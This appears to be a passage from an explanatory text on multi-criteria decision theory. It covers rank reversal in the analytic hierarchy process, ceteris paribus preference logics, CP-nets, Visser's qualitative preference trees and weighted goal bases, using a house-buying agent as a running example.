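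Saaty replies that new alternatives should sometimes change the order of the old ones. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, he gives the example of a woman choosing between two hats. She prefers hat A for its style until the shop produces a second hat just like it. She now risks meeting somebody in the same hat, so she buys B. Saaty calculates scores of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B at first, then 0.238 for A and 0.514 for B after the copy appears. He also argues that somebody who has eaten in few restaurants has no settled standards for judging them, and that seeing one more may change those standards. For people with enough experience, AHP has an "absolute" mode, which scores each alternative against fixed standards, so adding an alternative never reverses the order of the old ones.

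The hat example shows that a reversal can be reasonable when choosing hats, but it doesn't justify the arithmetic. In Saaty's own numbers, the woman at first finds A and B equally rare, and after the copy appears she finds B six times as rare. Any method would respond to that change in her answers, and an additive value function with rarity among its attributes would also switch to B. α changed none of its answers when the builder finished the second house, yet the order reversed, regardless of whether α cares that a neighbour has the same floor plan.

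Schoner considers a rank reversal justified only if the new alternative leads people to revise a comparison or reminds them of a criterion they had left out. He also considers the defence that nobody should enter copies of an alternative. Suppose he prefers tennis to golf, then hears about hiking, which he rates the same as tennis on both enjoyment and exercise. Hiking isn't a copy of tennis, but AHP may now rank golf first, even though it is the activity he likes least.

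Harker and Vargas answered Dyer in the same issue of *Management Science*, in *Reply to "Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process" by J. S. Dyer* (1990). As Schoner quotes them, they accept that the ordinary method requires the weights of the criteria to be independent of the alternatives. When they aren't, the decision maker should use Saaty's *supermatrix*, a version in which the alternatives feed back into the weights. Schoner argues that this concedes nearly everything, and illustrates it with three houses whose real values are known:

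| House | Location | Size | Condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 8 | 30 |

In house A, location is worth four times as much as size, but in house B, size is worth two and a half times as much as location. The weights would be independent of the houses only if this ratio were the same in every house, and then one criterion would be enough to rank them all.

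A more recent defence, in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified* (Kazibudzki, 2022), is that the scores are only estimates, so examples that treat them as exact prove nothing. Error in the estimates is a good reason not to trust a lead of 0.525 to 0.475. But the reversal in α's case occurs with exact and perfectly consistent answers, so errors of judgement can't be its cause.

Belton and Gear's own remedy was to divide each set of scores by the best one instead of by the sum. Adding a copy of an alternative then doesn't change the ranking, but the ranking can still reverse when the best alternative on some criterion is added or removed. Holder found an example in a published study that had used this method to compare computer operating systems for British Airways. DB2 was narrowly ahead of TPF, but when Holder removed the third candidate and rescaled the scores, TPF won by 0.68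 to 0.62.

Schoner favours two remedies, both of which change the question used to set the weights. The first asks how many times more the location of all the houses under consideration is worth than their size. For houses A and B the ratio is 24 to 15, and adding C makes it 44 to 17, so the weights depend on which houses are listed. The second links the criteria through a single house. If house A's location is worth four times its size and four times its condition, comparisons within each criterion supply the remaining values. For example, B's location is worth a fifth of A's, and its size twice A's. The resulting totals for A, B and C are 30, 15 and 30. Adding a fourth house can't change the order of these three, because the link between the criteria depends only on house A.

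## Goals and preferences with all else equal

α may have no idea whether quietness deserves a weight of 0.08 or 0.15, but it can be sure that the quieter of two otherwise identical houses is better. Several logicians and computer scientists have tried to build a theory of preference from statements like this one, without weights. Visser (2012), in *Qualitative multi-criteria preference representation and reasoning*, worked on the Pocket Negotiator, a program meant to advise people who are bargaining over a job or a house. Most such programs represent their users' preferences by numerical utilities, and Visser objects that people find these hard to supply.

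An agent whose preferences aren't expressed as numbers can also leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, whereas a value function ranks every pair. A partial order can represent the fact that α has never decided how much quiet it would give up for an evening out.

### Von Wright's preferences

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made the *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") preference a subject for logic in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). If α prefers a quiet house to a noisy one ceteris paribus, it prefers the quiet house in any pair of houses that differ only in noise. This doesn't commit α to preferring every quiet house to every noisy one.

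Two of von Wright's principles spell this out:

- *Expansion.* A house can be both large and quiet, so it isn't obvious what "I prefer large to quiet" means. Von Wright takes it to mean that α prefers a house that is large but not quiet to one that is quiet but not large.
- *Amplification.* The preference must hold whether any fact it doesn't mention is true in both outcomes or false in both. Someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella must do so with boots on and also without boots. They may still prefer an umbrella and boots to a raincoat and no boots, because the boots aren't equal in that comparison.

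*Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008) distinguishes this from another common use of the phrase, "all else being *normal*". Someone who says they prefer red wine to white probably doesn't mean with fish. Their preference holds in normal circumstances, but it isn't a preference with all else equal, because it reverses when both wines are served with fish. A single exception rules out a preference in von Wright's sense, but even a preference without exceptions doesn't determine what α would trade for quiet.

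### What is a goal?

Programs that plan actions usually work towards goals, which are conditions that an outcome either meets or fails. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, asked what a goal implies about an agent's preferences. A goal can't imply that the agent prefers every outcome that meets it to every outcome that doesn't. A hungry monkey wants bananas, but it may get them after a long delay or slip on a peel, and some of those outcomes are worse than having no bananas.

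Their answer is a ceteris paribus preference. Describe each outcome by whether it meets condition g and by its levels on all other attributes, r. Then g is a *goal* if, for every r,

(g, r) is at least as good as (not g, r), whenever both outcomes are possible.

A goal g is *strict* if, for at least one setting r of the other attributes, the outcome with g is better than the outcome without it. This is close to requiring that g be preferentially independent of the other attributes, except that the agent may be indifferent to g in some circumstances.

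Given several goals, Wellman and Doyle rank one outcome at least as high as another if it meets every goal the other meets and the two are the same in every respect the goals don't cover.

Under this definition, "A and B" can be a goal even if A alone is not. For example, someone may want a garage with a car in it but consider an empty garage a waste of space. A planner that splits this goal in two and pursues each part separately may produce a result the person does not want.

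### What counts as "all else"

Whether something is a goal also depends on how the agent describes outcomes. In Wellman and Doyle's example, three facts describe an outcome: whether I am wearing a raincoat, whether I am out in the rain, and whether my dog has fleas. I want the raincoat if I am in the rain and not otherwise, so neither wearing it nor leaving it off is a goal.

Now suppose that somebody describes the same outcomes by four attributes:

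- I am wearing a raincoat.
- My dog has no fleas.
- I am wearing a raincoat and am not in the rain.
- I am not wearing a raincoat and am not in the rain.

If I am not in the rain, taking off the raincoat changes the last two attributes as well as the first, so all else isn't equal and the comparison doesn't count. That leaves only comparisons in the rain, where wearing the raincoat is better. Wearing a raincoat has therefore become a goal, although my preferences haven't changed. A different choice of attributes would make not wearing one a goal.

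α's tree has a similar problem. Both centrality and quietness depend on the neighbourhood, so a house can't become quieter while its centrality stays the same. No two houses differ only in quietness, which means that quiet is a goal for α by Wellman and Doyle's definition, but so is noise, since there is no pair to contradict either. α needs a separate measure of noise before a ceteris paribus preference for quiet can affect its choice.

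Wellman and Doyle suggest repairing the raincoat case by building the exception into the goal ("I am wearing a raincoat or not in the rain"), making the goal conditional on rain, or looking for a more fundamental goal, such as being dry. Computer scientists have developed the last two approaches and disagree about which is better.

### A logic that lists what is held equal

Van Benthem and colleagues put the list of things to be held equal into the language itself. Let Γ be a set of statements. In their logic, the formula ⟨Γ⟩≤φ is true at an outcome w if there is an outcome v such that

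- v is at least as good as w,
- v and w agree on every statement in Γ, and
- φ is true at v.

Suppose α ranks the current house first, the village house second and the downtown house last, as its weighted sum did. If Γ is empty, "⟨Γ⟩≤ quiet" is true at the downtown house, because the village house is better and quiet. If Γ contains "the house costs more than $200,000", the formula is false there, because no other house on the list is that expensive. The only outcome left is the downtown house itself, which is noisy.

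They then define A as better than B, all else equal, when no outcome with B is at least as good as an outcome with A that matches it on everything else. This requires a complete ranking of outcomes. Under a partial order, an outcome with B might fail to be at least as good only because the two were incomparable, which wouldn't show that A was better. So this definition gives up one of the reasons for avoiding numbers, which was to allow incomparable outcomes.

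It also departs from von Wright in how it treats an outcome that has both A and B. Such an outcome counts against the preference, because it is at least as good as itself. "Large is better than quiet" therefore fails if any possible house is both, whereas von Wright's expansion principle would exclude that house from the comparison. Transitivity can also fail, because what counts as "everything else" depends on which two statements are being compared. Van Benthem and colleagues consider it an advantage that their logic makes such shifts explicit.

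The logic has uses outside the theory of value. In a Nash equilibrium, for example, no player could do better while the others' choices stayed the same, so Γ is the list of those choices. Van Benthem and colleagues give a complete set of axioms for finite lists. Finding one for arbitrary infinite lists is still an open problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025).

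### CP-nets

Someone who wants a raincoat only in the rain has a *conditional* preference. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) represent such preferences as a network in *CP-nets*. Each attribute is a node, with arrows from its *parents*, the attributes that affect which of its levels the person prefers. A table at each node ranks the attribute's levels for every combination of its parents' levels, all else equal.

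Their best-known example is a man dressing for the evening. His tables contain the following:

- Jacket: black is better than white.
- Trousers: black are better than white.
- Shirt: red is better if the jacket and trousers match, because a white shirt would make the outfit too colourless. White is better if they don't match, because a red shirt would be too flashy.

The jacket and trousers are the parents of the shirt. There are eight possible outfits. The last column of the table concerns Visser's version of the example.

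| Outfit | Jacket | Trousers | Shirt | Good combination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black | black | red | yes |
| 2 | black | black | white | no |
| 3 | black | white | white | yes |
| 4 | white | black | white | yes |
| 5 | black | white | red | no |
| 6 | white | black | red | no |
| 7 | white | white | red | yes |
| 8 | white | white | white | no |

An *improving flip* changes one attribute to a level that its table ranks higher. One outfit is better than another if a series of improving flips leads from the worse to the better. To show that outfit 2 beats outfit 7, for example:

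1. Start with outfit 7 and change the jacket to black. This gives outfit 5.
2. The jacket and trousers no longer match, so change the shirt to white. This gives outfit 3.
3. Change the trousers to black. This gives outfit 2.

Boutilier and colleagues prove that for networks without cycles this method finds every comparison that follows from the tables. If no series of flips connects two outfits in either direction, each outfit ranks above the other in at least one ranking that fits the tables, so the two are incomparable in the network.

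Here outfit 1 is best, followed by 2. Outfit 3 beats 5, and 4 beats 6, but the network doesn't determine how 3 or 5 ranks against 4 or 6. All four beat 7, which beats 8. The tables therefore determine the preference in 24 of the 28 pairs.

### Finding the best and comparing the rest

To find the best outfit, the man picks the best level for each attribute without parents, then for each attribute whose parents he has already settled. If his black trousers are at the cleaner's, he sets the trousers to white, then picks the black jacket and then the white shirt, which gives outfit 3. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

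Comparing two given outcomes, which Boutilier and colleagues call a *dominance query*, can be much harder. To check whether outfit 3 beats outfit 7, a program might change the trousers first. This is an improving flip, but it leads to outfit 6, and no improving flip turns black trousers white again, so the program has to go back and change the jacket instead. A series may also have to change the same attribute several times. If the man continues from outfit 2 to outfit 1, the shirt will have gone from red to white and back to red.

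For attributes with two levels each, the difficulty depends on the shape of the network:

- If each attribute has at most one parent and there are no cycles, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of attributes.
- If the network has no loops even when one ignores the direction of the arrows, as in the evening-dress example, the time is still polynomial, provided that no attribute has more than a fixed number of parents.
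- If there can be loops of that sort but never more than one directed path between two attributes, the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

The paper first appeared in 2004 and left open the general case without cycles. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) showed that if networks may have cycles, dominance queries are PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder still. Testing whether the preferences in such a network are consistent is just as hard. Their proofs translate planning problems into CP-nets, which is natural because a series of flips is a plan for getting from one outcome to another.

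Many applications don't need dominance queries. For example, a shop that lists products in an order compatible with a customer's preferences only has to avoid putting a worse product above a better one. When the dependencies between attributes contain no cycles, the method of Boutilier and colleagues can produce such a list in time that grows with the number of attributes and the square of the number of products.

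### Why parents take priority

In a CP-net, getting a parent attribute wrong is worse than getting its child wrong. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. The tables rank all four dinners:

fish and white > fish and red > vegetable and red > vegetable and white

In the middle comparison, the better soup with the wrong wine ranks above the worse soup with the right wine. This follows from the diner's preference for fish soup with all else equal, which applies when both meals come with red wine. The diner didn't have to say whether soup matters more than wine.

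The priority doesn't settle every comparison. Suppose the diner also prefers meat to fish as a main course, and wants fish soup only before meat. Fish with vegetable soup and red wine violates only the main-course preference. Meat with vegetable soup and white wine satisfies that preference, but the soup is wrong for the meat and the wine is wrong for the soup. The network doesn't determine which of these two dinners the diner prefers.

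Indifference causes more trouble. Suppose a man doesn't care whether his jacket is black or white but wants his trousers to match it. If he enters this in a CP-net with the jacket as the parent, he contradicts himself:

1. With a black jacket, black trousers are better than white ones.
2. White trousers are equally good with a black jacket or a white one.
3. With a white jacket, white trousers are better than black ones.
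4. Black trousers are equally good with a white jacket or a black one.

He ends up ranking the outfit he started with below itself. His wish is sensible, but he still cares which jacket he wears when the trousers stay the same. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating jacket and trousers as one attribute, so that the two matching pairs can rank above the two that clash. Alternatively, they suggest using a network with a cycle, in which he prefers each garment to be the colour of the other.

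### The reason behind the condition

Visser objects that a conditional preference shows that one attribute depends on others, but not why. She proposes using the *underlying interest* as a criterion instead. What she calls interests are Keeney's fundamental objectives, although she counts any motive that leads to a preference.

In the evening-dress example, the man cares about the shirt's colour because he wants a good combination, one that is neither colourless nor flashy. Visser therefore replaces the shirt's colour with "good combination" and keeps the black jacket and black trousers as criteria, so none of the three criteria is conditional. One outfit beats another if it meets every criterion that the other meets and at least one more.

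Outfit 1 is still the best and outfit 8 the worst, but the order now settles only 19 pairs. Five pairs that the CP-net ranked have become incomparable:

- 2 and 3
- 2 and 4
- 5 and 7
- 6 and 7
- 2 and 7

Visser names the first four, and the fifth follows from her table. In each pair, the CP-net ranks the outfit with more black in the jacket and trousers higher, although the other is the better combination. For example, outfit 2 has a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt, which the man considers too colourless, while outfit 3 looks good but has white trousers.

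Visser sees no reason to assume that black trousers matter more than a good combination. If the man thinks they do, and thinks the same about the jacket, he can add those priorities and get exactly the CP-net's order. If he thinks the combination matters most, he can give it priority instead, and outfit 3 will rank above outfit 2.

In defence of CP-nets, the man said that black trousers were better with all else equal. If he meant it, he prefers outfit 2 to outfit 3, since they differ only in the trousers. But he may have imagined changing his shirt to suit them. An interviewer should ask him to compare the two outfits directly. If he prefers outfit 3, his preference for black trousers is conditional too.

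The two methods give different results because, when the trousers change, the CP-net holds the colour of the shirt constant, while Visser holds the quality of the combination constant. Wellman and Doyle hoped to limit this dependence on the choice of attributes. They state that if every combination of the chosen attributes is possible, a goal under that description is a goal under all others. The evening dress is a counterexample, since every combination is possible under both descriptions, but the goals differ. For a man who cares most about a good combination, black trousers are a goal when "good combination" is one of the attributes, but not when the shirt's colour replaces it.

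### A job offer

Visser's other example shows that interests can matter even when no attribute seems to depend on another. Mark is negotiating with a company called Jones about salary, position and working hours. His interests are wealth, status and time with his family. A high salary gives him wealth and status, a high position also gives him status, and a part-time job gives him family time.

| Contract | Salary | Position | Hours | Wealth | Status | Family time |
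|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | high | high | full-time | yes | yes | no |
| b | high | high | part-time | yes | yes | yes |
| c | high | low | full-time | yes | yes | no |
| d | high | low | part-time | yes | yes | yes |
| e | low | high | full-time | no | yes | no |
| f | low | high | part-time | no | yes | yes |
| g | low | low | full-time | no | no | no |
| h | low | low | part-time | no | no | yes |

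With all else equal among his interests, Mark likes b and d best and g least. He can't compare a or c with f until he decides whether wealth matters more than family time, and he can't compare e with h until he does the same for status and family time.

No ceteris paribus order with salary, position and hours as fixed criteria gives this result:

1. Contracts a and c differ only in position. Mark is indifferent between them, because the high salary already gives him status.
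2. Contracts e and g also differ only in position, and Mark prefers e.
3. If a high position is one of the criteria, a must beat c. If it isn't, e and g must be equally good. Either way, one of the two comparisons comes out wrong.

A CP-net can represent Mark's order exactly. If salary is the parent of position, the table for position can rank a high position above a low one when the salary is low and treat them as equal when the salary is high. The argument for interests therefore can't depend on the order alone.

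Storing Mark's interests separately from his preferences helps when he learns something new. Visser mentions that a high position might bring no status if the job is badly paid. If Mark comes to believe this, he no longer thinks contracts e and f would give him status, and he stops caring about position at all. His interests haven't changed, so a program that stores them separately only has to correct one factual rule. A program that stores a CP-net has to replace part of his preferences and can't explain the change. However, storing interests separately requires Mark to know what they are and how each term of the contract serves them, which takes more thought than filling in a table.

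### What incomparability costs

Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals alone don't give an agent enough information to choose. It also has to know how strongly it wants each goal and how the goals interact, so it again needs much of the information that α found hard to supply.

The problem grows with the number of goals. Suppose outcomes differ only in which of n goals they meet, and every combination is possible. All-else-equal comparison then ranks 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs of outcomes.

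| Goals | Pairs of outcomes | Pairs ranked | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 3 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| 5 | 496 | 211 | 43% |
| 10 | 523,776 | 58,025 | 11% |

An agent that tries to include every objective can therefore compare fewer of its options. It also can't safely treat incomparable options as equally good. Suppose α agrees to buy the village house for $190,000, then switches to the downtown house because it can't compare the two. The price of the village house rises to $200,000, and α switches back for the same reason. It ends up with the house it first chose but has to pay $10,000 more. α can refuse the last switch if it remembers the earlier offer, but its preferences between the two houses at their current prices give it no reason to.

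A partial order can still eliminate most of the contracts. Jones wants a manager, which requires the high position, and wants to save money, which requires the low salary. It doesn't care about hours. For every full-time contract there is a part-time one that Jones likes equally and Mark likes better, which eliminates a, c, e and g. Contract b is as good as d for Mark and better for Jones, and f is better than h for both. Only b and f are left. Both give Mark a high position and part-time hours, so the two sides only have to negotiate the salary.

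## Trees of ranked criteria

People may know which of two goals matters more without being able to say how much more. Such priorities are useful because all-else-equal comparison leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. Visser adds them in her *Qualitative Preference System*, a value tree that uses orderings instead of scores and priorities instead of weights.

### Variables, constraints and criteria

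*Variables* describe the outcomes, as attributes do in an ordinary value tree. For a holiday, they might include the destination, the price of the flight and whether the traveller has been there before.

*Constraints* are equations between variables. Some exclude impossible outcomes, such as a return visit to Barcelona by someone who has never been there. Others compute abstract variables from concrete ones:

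- cost = flight + hotel + food
- price per day = total price ÷ number of days
- swimming = beach or pool or lake

The tree can then refer to the abstract variables, which is how Visser represents underlying interests. In one of Visser's examples, Anne would rather go to Barcelona with Juan and to Rome with Mario, because she wants to travel with someone who speaks the language. If "speaks the language" is a variable, adding Seville and a friend called Carmen only requires stating that Seville is in Spain and Carmen speaks Spanish. A table of conditional preferences would need a new ranking of Anne's friends for every city.

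*Criteria* are the nodes of the tree. There are three kinds:

- A *simple criterion* orders the values of one variable. It prefers the outcome with the better value, whatever the rest of the outcome is like. If the variable is a yes-or-no question and the criterion prefers "yes", Visser calls it a *goal*.
- A *cardinality criterion* takes a vote among its parts. It ranks x at least as high as y if the parts that strictly prefer x are at least as numerous as the parts that prefer y or can't compare the two.
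- A *lexicographic criterion* gives its parts an order of priority. It ranks x at least as high as y if every part either does so too or is overruled by a more important part that strictly prefers x.

The order of priority may be incomplete. If a lexicographic criterion consists only of goals, with no priorities among them, it produces the all-else-equal order, in which the other goals are held equal.

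### Three holidays

Visser illustrates the difference between counting and priority with three holidays.

| Destination | Cost | Been there before? |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | €500 | yes |
| Barcelona | €350 | no |
| Paris | €700 | no |

There are two simple criteria. Economy prefers lower costs, and exploration prefers places the traveller hasn't been to. Barcelona beats Rome on both, and beats Paris on economy while matching it on exploration, so it comes first however the traveller combines the two criteria. Rome and Paris depend on the method:

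- If the traveller counts, Rome gets one vote for being cheaper and Paris gets one for being new, so they tie.
- If exploration has priority, Paris beats Rome.
- If economy has priority, Rome beats Paris.

A program that only has to recommend one holiday therefore doesn't need to ask about priorities until Barcelona is fully booked.

Priorities are more useful when there are more goals. Suppose Anne wants a place that is new to her, that is sunny, and where she or her friend speaks the language. Each goal is either met or not, so there are eight combinations and 28 pairs of combinations to compare.

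| How Anne combines her three goals | Pairs ranked | Pairs tied | Pairs incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No priorities | 19 | 0 | 9 |
| Counting all three | 22 | 6 | 0 |
| New first, no priority between the other two | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| New first, then counting the other two | 26 | 2 | 0 |
| New first, then language, then sun | 28 | 0 | 0 |

Anne settles seven of the nine open comparisons just by saying that novelty matters most. The fourth row needs a two-level tree, with a cardinality criterion inside a lexicographic criterion.

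### How counting can go round in circles

If α compares its three houses by counting votes, the village house beats each of the others two to one, although it came second in α's weighted sum. The count does not reflect that the village house costs $190,000 more than staying put.

Now suppose the owner of the downtown house cuts the price from $220,000 to $180,000, which makes it cheaper than the village house.

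| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | current | downtown | village |
| Fun | downtown | village | current |
| Comfort | village | current | downtown |

The village house still beats the current one on fun and comfort. The current house beats the downtown one on costs and comfort. But the downtown house now beats the village house on costs and fun. Each house loses to another on two of the three criteria, so α has no best choice. This is the Condorcet effect, which is better known from elections, where a majority of voters can prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A.

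Visser avoids such cycles by letting cardinality criteria count only goals. A goal divides outcomes into those that meet it and those that don't. When α compares two houses, the goals that both meet cancel out, so the house with more votes is the one that meets more goals in total. α therefore ranks the houses by their totals, and such a ranking can't contain a cycle.

For example, α could replace its three criteria with three goals: a price of at most $185,000, a neighbourhood at least as central as the village, and at least as much comfort as the current house. Each house meets two of these, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie. But α has to choose the cut-offs, and with a price limit of $195,000 the village house would meet all three goals and win.

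### Why priority is special

Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens (2002), in *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations*, proved that the lexicographic rule is the only way of combining arbitrary preference relations that satisfies certain natural conditions. Visser lists four:

- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* How two outcomes compare depends only on those two. The analytic hierarchy process violated this when a second village house put the downtown house ahead of the first.
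- *Based on preferences only.* The rule can use how each criterion ranks the outcomes, but nothing else about them. α's weighted sum needs more than this, because it also uses the size of each difference.
- *Unanimity with abstentions.* If some criteria prefer x to y and all the others are indifferent, the combined ranking must prefer x.
- *Preservation of transitivity.* If every criterion's ranking is transitive, the combined ranking must be too. Counting fails here.

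The case of two criteria shows why the conditions allow only rules based on priority. Suppose one holiday is better on economy and another is better on exploration. By the first two conditions, the rule must treat all such conflicts alike. It can always follow economy, always follow exploration, or always leave the two holidays unranked. The first two options give one criterion priority, and the third gives priority to neither.

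The only other possibility is to treat every conflict as a tie, as counting does. Rome for €500 then ties with both Paris for €700 and Paris for €600. By transitivity, the two Paris trips must also tie. But they differ only in cost, so unanimity requires the cheaper one to win.

This argument needs a criterion with at least three levels, here €500, €600 and €700. Yes-or-no goals have only two, and Visser points out that counting goals satisfies all four conditions.

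The theorem allows criteria to go unranked, since having no priorities at all is one case of the rule. Its second condition excludes weights from the start, so the theorem covers what an agent can do with rankings alone and isn't an argument against weights.

Andréka and colleagues describe their conditions as similar to those of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that any rule that meets such conditions and combines voters' complete rankings of three or more options into one complete ranking has a dictator, a voter whose strict preferences always prevail. A lexicographic criterion that ranks all its parts also has a dictator, its most important part. Leaving some parts unranked can avoid this, but then some outcomes will be incomparable.

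### What the trees can express, and at what cost

A tree can represent some orders that a CP-net can't. A wife would rather go to the theatre and her husband would rather watch football, but each cares most about going together. Her order is theatre together, football together, theatre alone, football alone. Visser represents it with an abstract variable, "together", as the first goal and the theatre as the second. In a CP-net, one person has to change plans before the other, so no single improving change leads from football together to theatre together. Visser also shows that for any acyclic CP-net, a tree of about the same size can preserve every strict preference, though it may add others.

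To compare two given outcomes, a program evaluates each node of the tree once, from the bottom up. A lexicographic node with k parts takes at most about k² checks. This is much easier than searching for a series of flips in a CP-net. Finding the best outcome can still be hard, because constraints may contain any logical formula. Even with a single goal, it can require determining whether a complicated formula can be true, which is the NP-complete satisfiability problem. Visser left the design of efficient algorithms for later work.

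### Preference from a list of priorities

Logicians have studied the simplest trees of this kind, those with a single lexicographic criterion whose yes-or-no parts are strictly ordered. de Jongh and Liu (2006), in *Optimality, Belief and Preference*, borrow the idea from optimality theory in linguistics, where a ranked list of constraints selects the correct form of an utterance from several candidates. In *Preference, priorities and belief* (2009), they call the constraints priorities.

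Their logic takes the list as primitive and derives preference from it. Their example is Alice, who is buying a house and cares about cost, quality and neighbourhood, strictly in that order. She prefers house x to house y if x meets the first constraint on which they differ. If both houses are within her budget and neither is well built, she prefers the one in the nicer neighbourhood. Comparing two houses takes at most one step per constraint.

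A list of n constraints divides houses into as many as 2ⁿ levels, so Alice's three give up to eight. The resulting preference is always reflexive, transitive and complete. De Jongh and Liu prove that these are the only general laws it obeys, because any complete ranking of finitely many houses can come from some list of constraints. They prove this by giving each house a constraint that only it meets, such as "is the village house", and putting these constraints in the order of the ranking. Such constraints are enough for the theorem but give little reason to buy a house. A ranking that fits a list of priorities therefore doesn't show that the agent had those priorities.

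The list makes it easy to describe how Alice changes her mind. A new constraint at the bottom only breaks ties. If she adds it at the top instead, her old preferences decide only between houses that satisfy it equally well. When she wins a million dollars in a lottery, she moves quality ahead of cost.

De Jongh and Liu also consider buyers who don't know all the facts. Suppose the first house is cheap and nobody knows what the second one costs. They describe three ways to proceed:

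- Alice chooses the first house, because she believes that it is cheap and doesn't believe this of the second. She will stick to her choice whatever she hears about quality or neighbourhood.
- Bob has no preference until he learns the cost of the second house.
- Carol prefers the first house only if she believes that it is better overall. She can't decide yet. If she hears that it is also well built and in a nice neighbourhood, and that the second house is neither, she can choose it without knowing what the second house costs, because it wins either way.

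Only Alice's method always ranks every pair, but it counts missing information against an option, so she wouldn't buy from a seller who forgot to state the price. Carol's method is more careful, but she has to work out what follows from her beliefs in every case she considers possible.

### Comparing the rules inside a logic

An agent can also apply other rules to a ranked list of properties. Visser's *Multi-Attribute Preference Logic* makes it possible to define several of these rules in one language and prove how they are related. Suppose being affordable matters most, then being close to work, then being large. House 4 in the table has none of these properties.

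| House | Affordable | Close to work | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no |

The logic covers three rules:

- *Best property met.* Compare the most important property that each house has. Houses 1 and 2 tie because both are affordable, then come 3 and 4. This violates unanimity, since house 1 has everything that house 2 has and is also close to work.
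- *Worst failure.* Compare the most important property that each house lacks. The order is 1, 2, and then a tie between 3 and 4, neither of which is affordable.
- *Lexicographic.* Find the most important property on which the houses differ. The order is 1, 2, 3, 4.

The primitive elements are possible worlds and a ranking of them. Each property has its own group of worlds, and the groups are ranked by importance. A house has identical copies in the groups for all the properties it has, and a house without any goes into an extra group at the bottom. In this language, house i is lexicographically better than house j if

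E(i ∧ ¬◇= j ∧ □<(◇= i ↔ ◇= j))

Here E means "there is a world where", ◇= j means "house j has a copy in this group", and □< means "in every more important group". The formula therefore requires that house i have some property that house j lacks, and that the two agree on every more important property. For houses 1 and 2, that property is closeness to work.

Visser proves that if either of the first two rules ranks one house strictly above another, the lexicographic rule does too. The first two rules therefore never rank two houses in opposite orders, though one may rank a pair that the other leaves tied, as the worst-failure rule does with houses 1 and 2. Visser assumes that all properties are yes-or-no and that no two are equally important, and leaves the logic's computational complexity and a complete set of axioms for future work.

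### Putting the numbers back

Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009), in *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals*, keep the logical formulas but give each one a number. A *goal base* is a list of formulas with weights, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of the weights of the formulas it makes true. α's utility function for quiet and space, when each is either at its best or at its worst, becomes

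- quiet: 0.4
- large: 0.4
- quiet and large: 0.2

A house with both is worth 1, and a house with only one of them is worth 0.4, as before. But another goal base gives exactly the same utilities:

- quiet: 0.6
- large: 0.6
- quiet or large: −0.2

The first list contains a bonus for having both, and the second contains a deduction for having at least one. α's choices can't show which list is the better description. Uckelman and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if goals may contain only "and", or only "or", without negation. For example, the weight of "quiet and large" in the first list is the utility of having both, minus the utility of having each one alone, plus the utility of having neither: 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.2.

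What a goal base can express depends on which formulas and weights it may contain:

- Single features and their negations give exactly the additive functions.
- Formulas with at most k features give the functions in which at most k features interact at a time.
- Formulas of any length give every utility function on yes-or-no features.
- Formulas without negation, if all weights are positive, give every non-negative function that never falls when a feature is added.

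Some forms are also much shorter than others. Suppose a house is worth 1 if it has at least one feature from each of ten pairs (a bath or a shower, a garden or a balcony, and so on), and 0 otherwise. One formula with twenty features expresses this. If all weights are positive and each goal can only join features or their negations with "and", the goal base needs at least 1,024 goals.

Calculating the utility of an outcome is always easy, because a program only has to check each formula once. Finding the best outcome is harder. Uckelman and colleagues show that deciding whether any outcome reaches a given utility is NP-complete, even if no formula has more than two features. The problem is easy if every formula is a single feature or its negation. It is also easy if all weights are positive and no formula contains a negation, because the best outcome then has every feature, but a buyer usually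 can't have every feature.

Weighted goals include strict priorities as a special case. If Alice gives cost a weight of 4, quality 2 and neighbourhood 1, she gets the same eight levels as in her ranked list. Each weight exceeds the sum of those below it, so meeting a higher goal outweighs meeting all the lower ones together, as "strictly in that order" requires.

### One euro against everything else

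A traveller who puts economy first must choose Rome for €500 over Paris for €501, even though Paris is new to them and the hotel there is far better and has a pool for the children. Van der Weide and colleagues raise the same problem with a house that is one dollar cheaper. If α puts costs first and no two houses have the same price, α has no reason to consider fun and comfort.

A defender of priorities can answer that Alice's top criterion should be staying within her budget rather than minimizing cost, so one dollar matters only if it takes her over the limit. Some limits are real. α can borrow at most $200,000, so it has good reason to rule out a $220,000 downtown house before considering restaurants. But under this criterion, the village house at $190,000 and the current house at $0 are equally good. If fun is the next criterion, α buys the village house without weighing its price.

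Visser's system also allows a more flexible answer, which is to split each variable into several goals and count them. For a journey, the goals might be

- a cost of at most €100, at most €150 and at most €200
- a travel time of at most 2 hours, at most 4 hours and at most 6 hours

A trip that costs €160 and takes 2 hours meets four of these, while one that costs €150 and takes 6 hours meets three. The faster trip therefore ranks higher, although it would rank lower if cost had priority.

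Visser suggests using such goals only where they are needed. In her example of two people planning a city trip, Susan cares first about the destination and then the cost, while Bob cares first about the length and then the quality of the hotel. They begin with separate branches, then merge them into one list, with length first and hotel quality last. When Bob objects that a better hotel can make up for a higher price, they replace only cost and hotel quality with goals.

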